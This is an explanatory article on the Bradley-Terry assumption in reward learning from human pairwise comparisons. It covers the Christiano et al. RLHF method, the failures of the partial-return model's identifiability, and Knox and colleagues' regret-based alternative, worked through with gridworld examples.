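# The Bradley-Terry assumption in reward learning from human comparisons

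## How a reward function is learned from pairwise comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a computer system to behave as people want when nobody can write down a formula for that behaviour. A person compares two examples of what the system did and says which is better. An algorithm uses many such comparisons to estimate a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the system does. A second algorithm then trains the system to maximise this reward.

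Learning a reward function from people's answers requires a *choice model*, a formula for the probability that a person prefers one example to the other, given some reward function. Most work in the field uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, and scores each example by summing the rewards within it. The summing is a separate assumption that the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't require.

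### States, rewards and values

For example, a robot might have to cross a three-by-three floor of tiles, with columns A to C from left to right and rows 1 to 3 from bottom to top. It starts on A1, and the task ends when it reaches C3. It can move one tile north, south, east or west, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was, as in *Gridworld*, an online version of a textbook example by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. The middle tile, B2, is muddy. The robot loses 5 points for a move onto the mud and 1 point for any other move.

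The tile the robot stands on is the *state*, and the move it makes is the *action*. A *transition* is one step, consisting of a state, an action and the state that follows. The outcome of each move is certain on this floor, though on a slippery floor the same move could end on different tiles with different probabilities. The *reward* for a transition is −5 if it ends on the mud and −1 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A task with these parts is called a Markov decision process.

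The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment until the task ends. Going around the mud through A2, A3 and B3 takes four moves and has a return of −4. Cutting through the middle also takes four moves but has a return of −8. Many tasks also have a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies each reward once for every step it lies ahead. With a factor of 0.9, the route around the mud has a discounted return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.73, or about −3.44. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a factor of 1, which means no discounting, by default for tasks that end. The calculations below also use 1.

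A *state value* is the return that a policy can expect from a given state onward. It depends on the policy. From A2, a policy that cuts through the mud collects −5, −1 and −1, so under that policy the value of A2 is −7. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in any state. From A2 it goes round and collects −3. Where no policy is named, "state value" means the value under optimal behaviour, written V*. For the nine tiles these values are:

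| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 3** | −2 | −1 | 0 (goal) |
| **Row 2** | −3 | −2 (mud) | −1 |
| **Row 1** | −4 (start) | −3 | −2 |

The mud tile has a value of −2, no worse than A3 or C1, because the robot loses the 5 points when it enters the tile, and a robot already there is two moves from the goal.

An *action value*, written Q*, is the expected return from making one particular move first and behaving optimally afterwards. On this floor it is the reward for the move plus the value of the tile where the move ends. Subtracting the state value gives the *optimal advantage*:

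$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

It measures how much an action changes the expected return compared with the best action in that state, so it is zero for a best action and negative for any other. For a robot on A2:

| Move | Ends on | Reward | Value of that tile | Action value | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | A3 | −1 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| West | A2 (wall) | −1 | −3 | −4 | −1 |
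| South | A1 | −1 | −4 | −5 | −2 |
| East | B2 (mud) | −5 | −2 | −7 | −4 |

Bumping into the wall wastes one move, while going south wastes two because the robot has to come back. Both moves earn a reward of −1, so they differ only in the values of the tiles where they end.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function and the algorithm looks for a policy with a high return. A reward based on the amount of mud on a floor is easy enough to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of much harder tasks, where a simple hand-written reward will often produce behaviour that scores well but satisfies nobody. People can still recognise a well-scrambled egg, so the method needs a way to turn that recognition into numbers.

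### The Bradley-Terry model

Statisticians had met this problem long before, in food tasting. As Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains, no natural measuring scale exists for taste or smell, and tasters judge more easily, and tire less, when they have only a few samples before them at a time. So the experimenter offers two samples and records which one the taster prefers. Bradley and Terry's model gives every item *i* a positive number π, its worth, and sets the probability of choosing *i* over *j* at

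$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

Bradley and Terry give an example with roast pork from hogs on three diets. A judge compared the pork from each pair of diets five times, fifteen comparisons in all, and preferred the first diet once and the other two seven times each. The worths that make those choices most probable are 0.05 for the first diet and 0.47 for each of the others. The model then gives a 90% probability that the judge prefers the second diet to the first.

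Reward learning uses the same model in another notation. Let the *score* of an item be the logarithm of its worth. The formula then becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. Each extra point multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, so the curve flattens quickly, and raising the difference from 4 to 8 adds less than two percentage points.

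The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 3 and 2 predict the same choices as scores of 103 and 102, because adding the same constant to both leaves the difference unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show how far apart two items are, but not where zero is on the scale. Doubling all the scores, however, changes the predictions. A gap of 1 becomes a gap of 2, and the probability of choosing the higher-scored item rises from 0.73 to 0.88, which describes a more consistent chooser. Some versions of the formula include a separate "temperature" for this consistency, but Knox and colleagues point out that when choices are noisy, rescaling the reward has the same effect and the temperature can usually be omitted.

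The formula has several independent origins. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed it for chess in the late 1920s, and Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, collect more than a dozen arguments that lead to it. One argument assumes that odds multiply along a chain, so if the odds of X over Y are 2 to 1 and those of Y over Z are 3 to 1, then those of X over Z must be 6 to 1. Under mild conditions, this rule implies that each item has a single score and that the log-odds of one item over another equal the difference between their scores.

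Another derivation of the Bradley-Terry formula, and the one most often mentioned in reward learning, starts from an axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under this axiom, removing an option from a menu of any size doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of choosing the others. Suppose a person offered X, Y and Z picks them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If Z is removed, X and Y keep their ratio of 5 to 3, so the probability of X rises to 0.625. Choices obey the axiom if and only if every option has a fixed worth and its probability is its share of the total worth on the menu. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. An older model by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone uses a normal curve instead of a logistic curve, and according to Hamilton and colleagues the two models usually fit data about equally well.

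### From choices to a reward function

Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI and DeepMind, extended learning from comparisons, an existing method, to deep neural networks and to tasks such as Atari games and simulated robots. Their system has two networks, the policy and the *learned reward*. The learned reward is an estimate of the *true reward*, which is the reward function that expresses what the person judging wants. Both networks start untrained, and the policy acts at random at first.

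The policy acts for a while, and the system cuts *segments* out of the record. A segment is a short stretch of behaviour, stored as a sequence of states and actions. In the 2017 experiments, each lasted one to two seconds. The two segments being compared generally begin from different states, because the system cannot reset the robot or game to a chosen state. The *evaluator*, the person who judges them, watches both as video clips and says that one is better, that they are equally good, or that they cannot be compared. The system discards pairs judged incomparable. An answer took three to five seconds on average. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found it much easier to compare segments consistently than to score them consistently.

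The system trains several copies of the reward network on different samples of the evaluator's answers, draws about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, and sends the evaluator the pairs on which the copies disagree most. On some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

The next step is to fit the learned reward to the answers. For each segment the system adds up the learned rewards of its steps, and this sum is the segment's score in the Bradley-Terry formula. Writing σ¹ and σ² for the two segments and r̂ for the learned reward,

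$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

The sums contain no discount factor. Christiano and colleagues remark that this assumes the evaluator does not care when things happen within a segment, and that discounting would also have been reasonable.

A good learned reward gives high probability to the answers that the evaluator really gave. The measure of failure is the *cross-entropy loss*, which runs over all the labelled pairs:

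$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \left[\, \mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \,\right]$$

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are 1 and 0 if the evaluator preferred the first segment, 0 and 1 if the evaluator preferred the second, and one half each for a tie. For a clear preference, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the evaluator's answer. Minimizing the loss makes the observed answers as probable as possible, which is how Bradley and Terry estimated the worth of pork. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes the method as logistic regression on reward differences.

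Suppose an evaluator compares two segments on the tiled floor. In the first, the robot goes from A1 to A2 to A3. In the second, it goes from A1 to A2 and then east onto the mud. The evaluator prefers the first. If the half-trained learned reward is −1 for a clean move and −2 for a move onto the mud, the rewards sum to −2 for the first segment and −3 for the second. The gap of 1 gives a predicted probability of 0.73 for the evaluator's answer, so the loss for this pair is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the evaluator had preferred the second segment, the loss would have been −log 0.27, or 1.31. An untrained network that gave every move the same reward would have predicted 0.50, for a loss of 0.69. With the true reward of −5 for a move onto the mud, the gap would be 4, the predicted probability would be 0.98, and the loss would be 0.02.

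Both segments begin with the same move, so its reward cancels and the difference in total reward comes entirely from the second move. Comparing many pairs of segments that overlap in different ways can therefore yield rewards for single steps, even though people judge only whole segments. A constant added to the reward of every step would also cancel, as long as the segments have equal length. That is why Christiano and colleagues normalize the learned reward to an average of zero before they use it.

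The size of the gap depends on how consistently the evaluator prefers one segment. If she prefers the clean segment in 98 of 100 repetitions, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 3.9, where the formula gives a probability of 0.98. If she prefers it every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimizes it. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the general condition for finite scores is that, for every split of the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other at least once. In practice, a penalty on large network weights keeps the learned reward within bounds.

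Christiano and colleagues modified the formula by assuming that one answer in ten is random, since people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. With a reward gap of 4, the predicted probability that a person picks the option with the higher reward is then about 0.93 instead of 0.98, and it never exceeds 0.95, however wide the gap.

The policy network is then trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the sum of learned rewards, using whatever algorithm suits the task. As the policy visits new states, the system cuts new segments from them for the evaluator to compare. Policy training, comparison and reward fitting run in parallel, and the system requests comparisons less often as training goes on. Comparisons need to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the beginning, the learned reward captured only part of the true one.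 In the game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on without end.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested the full procedure on tasks with a known reward, which was hidden from the learner. The comparisons came from human contractors or from a synthetic evaluator, a program that always picks the segment with the higher sum of true rewards. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons brought the policy close to one trained directly on the true reward, and human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On Atari, with 5,500 human answers per game, the method learned substantially on most of the seven games but never got past the first level of Qbert with human evaluators. The method also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no existing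 reward function, from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

### Use today

Nine years later the formula and the loss are still the default. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, call Bradley-Terry preferences "a standard assumption in RLHF" and adopt the model in experiments on pandemic rules, insulin doses and highway driving. Robotics researchers still alternate between fitting the reward and training the policy, but the evaluator need not be human. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model labels the behaviour of a simulated robot arm. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes the method for self-driving cars, with annotators choosing the more ethically appropriate of two drives and the reward summed over each drive. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes the formula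 as commonly used when the learner has only a fixed archive of segments and cannot collect new behaviour. The formula's best-known use is in chat assistants, where the evaluator compares two written responses. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call it the foundational preference model for that use.

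## The assumption that only accumulated reward counts

In reward learning, "the Bradley-Terry assumption" usually stands for three claims at once:

1. Each option has a single score, and a choice depends only on the two scores.
2. The probability of a choice is the logistic function of the difference between the scores.
3. The score of a segment is the sum of the rewards inside it.

Bradley and Terry's own model contains only a single score for each item and the logistic curve. Knox and colleagues call the sum of the rewards within a segment its *partial return*. The *partial-return model*, which Christiano and colleagues fitted, is the Bradley-Terry model with partial return as the score.

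Each claim can fail while the others hold. A group of evaluators who disagree can produce circular preferences, in which most choices favour X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, and single scores can't represent these. The logistic curve is wrong if people's mistakes follow another pattern, such as the one random answer in every ten that Christiano and colleagues assumed. When Knox and colleagues fitted the partial-return model to 1,812 human choices, adding a constant share of random answers did not improve its predictions.

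According to *SP3O* (2026), which trains policies on segment comparisons without a separate reward model, most existing work assumes that preferences depend only on a segment's undiscounted return, the sum of its rewards. This assumption is convenient because a sum splits into rewards for single steps. The sum is also easier to compute than a state value, since it requires only the segment and a reward function, whereas a state value requires working out what a good policy would do next.

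### What the sum leaves out

The floor with the muddy middle tile shows what the partial-return model leaves out. The two segments in each row below have the same partial return, so the model predicts that evaluators will split evenly between them.

| What differs | One segment | The other segment | Partial return of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| End state | From A2 north to A3 | From A2 south to A1 | −1 |
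| Start state | From A1 to A2 to A3 | From B3 to A3, then a bump into the wall | −2 |
| Actions not taken | From A1 to A2 to the mud, with all routes open | The same moves, with walls closing off A3 and C1 | −6 |
| Luck | From A2 the robot steers north but slips onto the mud | From A2 the robot steers east onto the mud | −5 |
| Order of events | From A2 to the mud, to B3, then a bump into the wall | From A2 a bump into the wall, then to the mud, then to B3 | −7 |

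In the first row, one robot ends two moves from the goal and the other ends four moves away. In the second, both end on A3, but one has come two moves closer to the goal and the other has moved away from it. With A3 and C1 closed off, every route to the goal crosses the mud, so the move that was a mistake on the open floor becomes the best one available. On the slippery floor, the move the robot tries to make can differ from the move that happens.

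A discount factor would make the score depend on the order of events. With a factor of 0.9, the segment that reaches the mud first has a discounted sum of −6.71 and the other has −6.31, so the model predicts that people will choose the segment that reaches the mud later 60% of the time. Knox and colleagues are sceptical of this fix, because research in psychology and economics has found that people don't usually discount by a constant factor per step.

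Some of these gaps arise because the two segments start or end differently, so they disappear when both segments begin in the same state and run until the task ends. The short clips that Christiano and colleagues used generally met neither condition.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one clip, the car starts out safe and ends a moment before a bad crash. It hasn't hit anything yet, so its rewards sum to 0. In the other, a crash is already likely at the start, but the car escapes with a scrape. The scrape has a negative reward, so this clip has the lower partial return. If that reward is -4, the partial-return model gives a 98% probability that an evaluator prefers the car that is about to crash. The size of the crash penalty, whether 50 points or 50,000, doesn't affect this probability, because the clip ends before the crash.

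Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would prefer the car that escapes, though they offer this as an intuition rather than a finding. Extending the clip by a second would fix this case by including the crash in the sum. But any clip that stops before the task ends omits later events, which may matter more than the ones it shows.

Their other example is a lottery ticket. Suppose a ticket costs $2 and has one chance in ten million of winning $1 million. The expected winnings are 10 cents, so buying a ticket loses $1.90 on average. In a segment where the ticket wins, the partial return is 999,998, against 0 for keeping the money, and the model predicts that an evaluator is practically certain to prefer the purchase. In a segment where the ticket loses, the partial return is −2, and the model predicts a 12% chance that the evaluator prefers the purchase.

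The ticket example is weaker evidence against the model than the car example, because an evaluator who wants to say which outcome she prefers is right to pick the winning ticket. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training and question design affect which one they judge. Judging outcomes need not lead to a bad policy. If the learned reward is right for both the win and the loss, policy training weights them by their probabilities, and buying the ticket has a lower expected reward than not buying it. This only works if the sizes of the learned rewards are right, and comparisons don't always provide enough information to determine them.

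### Identifiability

Even if evaluators choose exactly as the partial-return model predicts, their choices may not be enough to train the right policy. A choice model is *identifiable* if unlimited choices generated by it determine the set of optimal policies.

Knox and colleagues call a choice model identifiable if a learner with unlimited data would always learn a reward function and discount factor that have the same optimal policies as the true ones. The data consist of every possible pair of segments of a given length, each labeled infinitely many times by the choice model using the true reward. The learner may pick any reward function and discount factor that minimize cross-entropy loss. The condition must hold for every task and segment length, so a single counterexample shows that a model is not identifiable.

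This is less demanding than recovering the true reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls a reward function partially identifiable, or ambiguous, if another reward function would produce exactly the same feedback. Such ambiguity can be harmless. The robot can't jump straight from A1 to C3, so comparisons can't determine the reward for that move, but no policy depends on it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out more generally in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that ambiguity is a problem only if the reward functions that fit the data lead to different results in the intended use.

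Knox and colleagues prove that the partial-return model can fail their test when evaluators make no mistakes, when episodes vary in length, or when segments are one step long.

### Evaluators who make no mistakes

For example, an agent might have two actions. The safe action always earns 0 points. The risky action is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10 points. The task ends after either action, so the only possible segments are a win, a safe outcome and a loss.

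The risky action earns 0.5 points on average if a win is worth 11 and loses 0.5 points on average if a win is worth 9, so an optimal policy takes it only in the first case. In both cases, an evaluator who always picks the higher partial return ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss. She would give the same answers for any positive win, so her answers can't show which action is best, however many she gives.

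Logistic noise changes this in principle, because an evaluator who sometimes picks the lower score does so less often as the gap widens. The two cases then produce different choice probabilities, but only just. The table gives the frequency of reversed answers, in which the evaluator picks the segment with the lower partial return:

| Comparison | If a win is worth 11 | If a win is worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
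| Win against safe | 1 in 59,875 | 1 in 8,104 |
| Safe against loss | 1 in 22,027 | 1 in 22,027 |
| Win against loss | 1 in 1.3 billion | 1 in 178 million |

The evaluator prefers the win to the safe outcome 99.988% of the time if the win is worth 9, and 99.998% of the time if it is worth 11. In 8,000 comparisons of those two segments, she would give about one reversed answer in the first case and have roughly a one in eight chance of giving any in the second. A learner with a few thousand comparisons would usually get the same data either way.

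Dividing every reward by ten leaves the best action unchanged but makes the evaluator much less consistent. She now prefers the win to the safe outcome 75% of the time if the win is worth 1.1 points, and 71% of the time if it is worth 0.9. About a thousand comparisons would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases.

The learner therefore infers the sizes of the rewards from the evaluator's mistakes. Skalse and colleagues explain that noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the returns, whereas logistic noise also reveals the distances between them, though this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If the evaluator in the original example, with a loss of 10 points, answers at random one time in ten, they choose the better outcome about 95% of the time in all three comparisons, whether a win is worth 11 or 9. A learner that fits the plain logistic formula to these answers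 will place the win as far above the safe outcome as the loss is below it, so the learned reward makes the two actions almost exactly equal.

Knox and colleagues accept that perfectly consistent evaluators are rare, but they call reliance on such specific noise "an undesirable crutch", since researchers usually add noise to a model to allow for human error. The calculation above supports them on a practical point, because the problem appears even with an imperfect evaluator if the rewards are large compared with her mistakes.

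The failure can also occur in tasks without randomness. In another of their proofs, an agent can leave by an exit or take a detour. Suppose the exit loses 10 points and the detour takes two moves. If each move loses 4 points, the detour loses 8 and is the better choice. If each move loses 6, the detour loses 12 and the agent should use the exit. In both cases, a consistent evaluator who sees one step at a time ranks the exit below every other move and the other moves equal. Two-step segments would distinguish the two cases, but Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar task, with a longer detour, for any fixed segment length.

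They also tested the partial-return model on grid tasks, using a program to label segments by partial return. Across 30 randomly generated tasks with noiseless labels, learning improved markedly as segments grew from one step to 20. The improvement was smaller when the labels had logistic noise.

A further test used five-by-five grids with a safe exit worth 50 points and risky exits that paid one of two amounts with equal probability. Each setting had ten tasks, and each task had 3,000 comparisons of three-step segments:

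| Payments at a risky exit | Near-optimal policies, noiseless labels | Near-optimal policies, logistic labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or −50 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 or −1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 1,000 or −50 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 or −1,000 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

With logistic noise, the learner succeeded in one of the two settings where it had failed without it. In these tests the learner used the correct choice model, so a mismatch with human judgement can't explain the failures.

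### A constant added to every reward

Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the choice probabilities between segments of equal length, because the constant cancels out, but it may completely change the best policy.

On the tiled floor, adding 2 points per step makes a clean move worth 1 and a move onto the mud worth −3. The segment from A1 to A2 to A3 goes from −2 to 2, and the segment from A1 to A2 to the mud goes from −6 to −2. The gap is still 4 points, so the model still predicts that the clean segment will be chosen 98% of the time. But the robot now earns a point for every clean move and stops earning when it reaches C3. A direct route to the goal collects 4 points, while a robot that bumps into a wall forever collects points without limit. The added constant has made avoiding the goal more rewarding than reaching it, and comparisons of equal-length segments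 can't reveal the change. This problem remains however noisy the answers are, unlike the problem with consistent evaluators.

The constant does damage only when episodes can vary in length. If every episode from a given state has the same number of steps, the constant adds the same total to each, and their ranking doesn't change. The ranking also stays the same in tasks that never end. Tasks that stop at success or failure generally vary in length, and Knox and colleagues report that the problem arose dramatically in their experiments.

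Practical systems have to use some constant. Christiano and colleagues shift the learned reward so that it averages zero, and Knox and colleagues list other devices that also fix the constant, such as limiting the range of the reward network's output or penalising large weights. They point out that the papers that use these devices don't discuss how the choice affects the learned behaviour. The choice matters on the tiled floor, where the robot has 32 possible moves, four from each tile except the goal, and four of the 32 end on the mud. The true reward averages −1.5 over all the moves, so shifting the average to zero makes a clean move worth 0.5, and the robot again does best by never reaching the goal.

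Knox and colleagues propose fixing one reward at a known value. They treat the end of a task as a state where the agent stays forever and earns 0, and they include segments that reach this state early. On the floor, one two-step segment might go from B3 to the goal and then stay there, for a partial return of −1. Another might go from A1 to A2 to A3, for −2. The model predicts that 73% of choices favour the segment that reaches the goal. With 2 points added to every real move, the partial returns become 1 and 2 and the prediction falls to 27%, so the evaluator's answers now distinguish the two reward functions.

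This repair had a large effect. The partial-return model produced a near-optimal policy when trained on all 1,812 human comparisons from a task in which a van makes a delivery on a grid. When Knox and colleagues removed only the pairs with early endings, the policy scored −12.7 on a scale where a policy that acts at random scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes a similar patch, which adds 50 artificially labeled segment pairs to each dataset.

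Knox and colleagues call their repair imperfect. It uses knowledge about the task that the comparisons don't contain, and it assumes that evaluators place no value on the time after the task ends. But a delivery van that finishes early may be free to make another delivery, and an evaluator who considers this would give that time a positive value.

### One-step segments and the discount factor

Discounting does not change the first reward in a segment. A one-step segment has only that reward, so its score is the same for every discount factor. Therefore, no number of comparisons between one-step segments can show how much future rewards should count.

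Suppose an agent can take 1 point now and stop, or take nothing now and 1.5 points on the next step. Waiting is worth 1.35 points with a discount factor of 0.9, so the agent should wait, but only 0.75 with a factor of 0.5, so it should take the point now. One-step comparisons can reveal the differences between rewards, but they can't distinguish between the two discount factors. Two-step comparisons can, if the segment that stops early counts as earning 0 on its second step. Under the partial-return model, evaluators would prefer the immediate point 41% of the time with a factor of 0.9 and 56% with a factor of 0.5.

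Knox and colleagues consider this a practical concern because the best-known systems that train language models on human comparisons use one-step segments.

### What other comparisons can reveal

Skalse and colleagues prove a result that seems to contradict this. If evaluators choose by discounted partial return with logistic noise, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every transition that can occur in the task, with no constant left undetermined.

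The results are compatible because Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between segments of any length, including an empty segment with no steps at all. An empty segment has a return of 0 whatever constant the learner adds to the rewards, so it provides a fixed zero. Writing P for the probability that the evaluator prefers a single step to the empty segment, the reward for the step is

$$r = \log \frac{P}{1 - P}$$

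On the tiled floor, evaluators would prefer a clean move to an empty clip 27% of the time, which gives the move a reward of −1. If its reward were 1, they would prefer it 73% of the time. Few researchers would show an evaluator an empty clip, but the early endings that Knox and colleagues use have the same effect, because the two segments then contain different numbers of real moves. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when segments have a minimum length.

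Comparisons of whole episodes reveal less about individual rewards but still enough to find an optimal policy. They can't rule out *potential-based shaping*, which adds to each reward the change in some function of the state from the current step to the next. Over a whole episode these changes cancel, apart from a term for the starting state, so optimal policies stay the same. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) states the result in terms of returns. The choice probabilities determine the return of every sequence up to a single constant, which doesn't affect the optimal policy. This constant is added once per episode, whereas the harmful constant on the tiled floor is added at every step and so raises the return of longer episodes more.

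Skalse and colleagues also consider an evaluator who compares gambles instead of single outcomes. In the safe-or-risky example, she would compare the safe outcome with an even chance of losing 10 or winning. If she goes by the average return, she takes the gamble when a win is worth 11 and refuses it when a win is worth 9, so the learner can tell the two cases apart even though she never makes a mistake. However, a video clip shows only one outcome, so she can't see the odds from it.

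These proofs assume unlimited data, a known discount factor and evaluators who choose exactly as the model describes. Skalse and colleagues say real data are unlikely to meet the last condition perfectly.

### Fixed-length episodes and a stated discount factor

A defender of the partial-return model can reply that good experimental design removes two of the three failures. If every episode has the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless. If the researcher states the discount factor, the learner doesn't have to infer it from the comparisons. Both are common practice, and Knox and colleagues suggest that researchers may force episodes to a fixed length partly because the partial-return model does badly when lengths vary.

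The reply is correct, but fixing the length of episodes can change the task. Suppose every episode on the tiled floor lasts ten steps. If the robot waits at the goal and earns 0 for the remaining steps, it still has a reason to get there quickly. If it instead goes back to A1 and keeps moving until the ten steps are over, every route that avoids the mud earns −10, so reaching the goal gains nothing. Knox and colleagues advise researchers who fix the length of episodes to explain what bias this introduces.

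A stated discount factor helps only if it matches how evaluators weigh the future, which nobody can observe directly. If it doesn't match, the learner will still find a reward function that fits the comparisons as well as possible, but the evaluators may not consider the resulting policy best.

Neither measure helps when evaluators are too consistent. The only defence then is that real people make enough mistakes, of roughly the right kind, to reveal the sizes of the rewards. A score based on regret, which measures how far a segment's decisions fall short of the best available, doesn't need such mistakes, because Knox and colleagues prove that it is identifiable even without noise.

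All of these repairs also assume that evaluators judge by partial return. Even with fixed-length episodes and a stated discount factor, the clip of the car about to crash has a return of 0 and the clip of the escape has a negative return, so the model still predicts that evaluators are more likely to prefer the crash clip.

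## Regret: judging a segment against the best available choice

An evaluator who prefers the clip in which a car escapes with a scrape may be judging the driving instead of the damage. One driver steers into trouble, while the other gets out of it with as little damage as possible. The evaluator compares what each driver did with the best that driver could have done, so she has to consider moves that appear in neither clip.

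Knox and colleagues turn this comparison into a number, the *regret* of a segment. Their *regret model* keeps the single score and the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model but uses regret, with its sign reversed, as the score:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1))}}$$

The segment with less regret is therefore the more likely choice.

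### Regret when every move has a certain outcome

Before a move, the best return still available is the value of the current state. After the move, it is the reward just received plus the value of the new state. The regret of the move is the difference between the two:

$$\text{regret}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = V^*(s_t) - \left[ r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) \right]$$

The regret of a segment is the sum over its moves. Each state in the middle of the segment appears twice in this sum, once with a minus sign as the end of one move and once with a plus sign as the start of the next, so its value cancels. For a segment of *n* moves, this leaves

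$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left[ \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n) \right]$$

which is the start value minus the partial return minus the end value.

On the tiled floor, a robot that goes from A1 to A2 and then onto the mud starts at a value of −4, collects a total reward of −6 and ends at a value of −2. Its regret is −4 + 6 + 2 = 4. All 4 points come from the move onto the mud, because going to A2 is one of the best moves from A1.

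Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, compare two paths on a grid where every move costs 1 point until the agent reaches a goal. Both paths are two moves long. One leads straight towards the goal and the other leads away from it. If both start five moves from the goal, the calculation is:

| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
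|---|---|---|
| Start value | −5 | −5 |
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| End value | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the partial-return model gives a probability of 0.50 that an evaluator prefers the path towards the goal, while the regret model gives 0.98. The starting distance makes no difference, since each move away from the goal wastes two moves from any position.

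The formula also changes the prediction for the two car clips. Suppose the reward is −4 for a scrape and −50 for a crash. The crash clip starts at a value of 0, has a partial return of 0 and ends at a value of −50 if the crash is unavoidable by then, so its regret is 50. The escape clip starts at a value of −4 if a scrape is the best the driver can do, has a partial return of −4 and ends at a value of 0, so its regret is 0. The model therefore predicts that evaluators almost always prefer the escape. The size of the crash penalty affects this prediction even though the clip stops before the crash, because the penalty lowers the value of the clip's last state.

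Chess is another case where the models make different predictions. If the only reward comes at the end of the game, every clip that stops earlier has a partial return of 0, so the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer a brilliant move to a blunder only half the time. A blunder has positive regret as soon as the player makes it.

### Regret when chance plays a part

The formula above goes wrong when the same action can lead to different states. Suppose A2 is slippery, so a robot steering north from there reaches A3 nine times in ten and slides onto the mud one time in ten. All other moves remain certain. Steering north then has an action value of 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × (−7) = −3.4. This is still the best option, so −3.4 is also the value of A2.

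If the robot steers north and slips, the formula gives a regret of −3.4 + 5 + 2 = 3.6, the same as if it had steered onto the mud on purpose. If it steers north and reaches A3, the formula gives −0.4, as if it had made a better decision than the best one possible.

Knox and colleagues correct this by taking luck out of the calculation. The luck in a move is the difference between how things turned out and what the action was worth on average:

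$$\text{luck} = \left[ r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) \right] - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$$

Adding this to the regret of the move cancels the bracket and leaves the state value minus the action value, which is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed. For a whole segment,

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right] = -\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

Steering north now has a regret of 0 whether or not the robot slips, and steering onto the mud has a regret of 3.6. The two formulas agree when outcomes are certain, because there is no luck to remove.

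Knox and colleagues call the formula that includes the effects of luck deterministic regret. With its sign reversed, it is the *change in expected return* over the segment, and they suggest it may still suit evaluators who judge by what happened instead of by what the agent decided.

The regret model separates four of the five pairs that the previous section listed as having equal partial returns:

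| One segment | The other segment | Regrets | Probability of preferring the one on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A2 north to A3 | From A2 south to A1 | 0 and 2 | 0.88 |
| From A1 to A2 to A3 | From B3 to A3, then a bump into the wall | 0 and 3 | 0.95 |
| From A1 to A2 to the mud, with all routes open | The same moves, with walls closing off A3 and C1 | 4 and 0 | 0.02 |
| From a slippery A2, steers north but slips onto the mud | From a slippery A2, steers east onto the mud | 0 and 3.6 | 0.97 |
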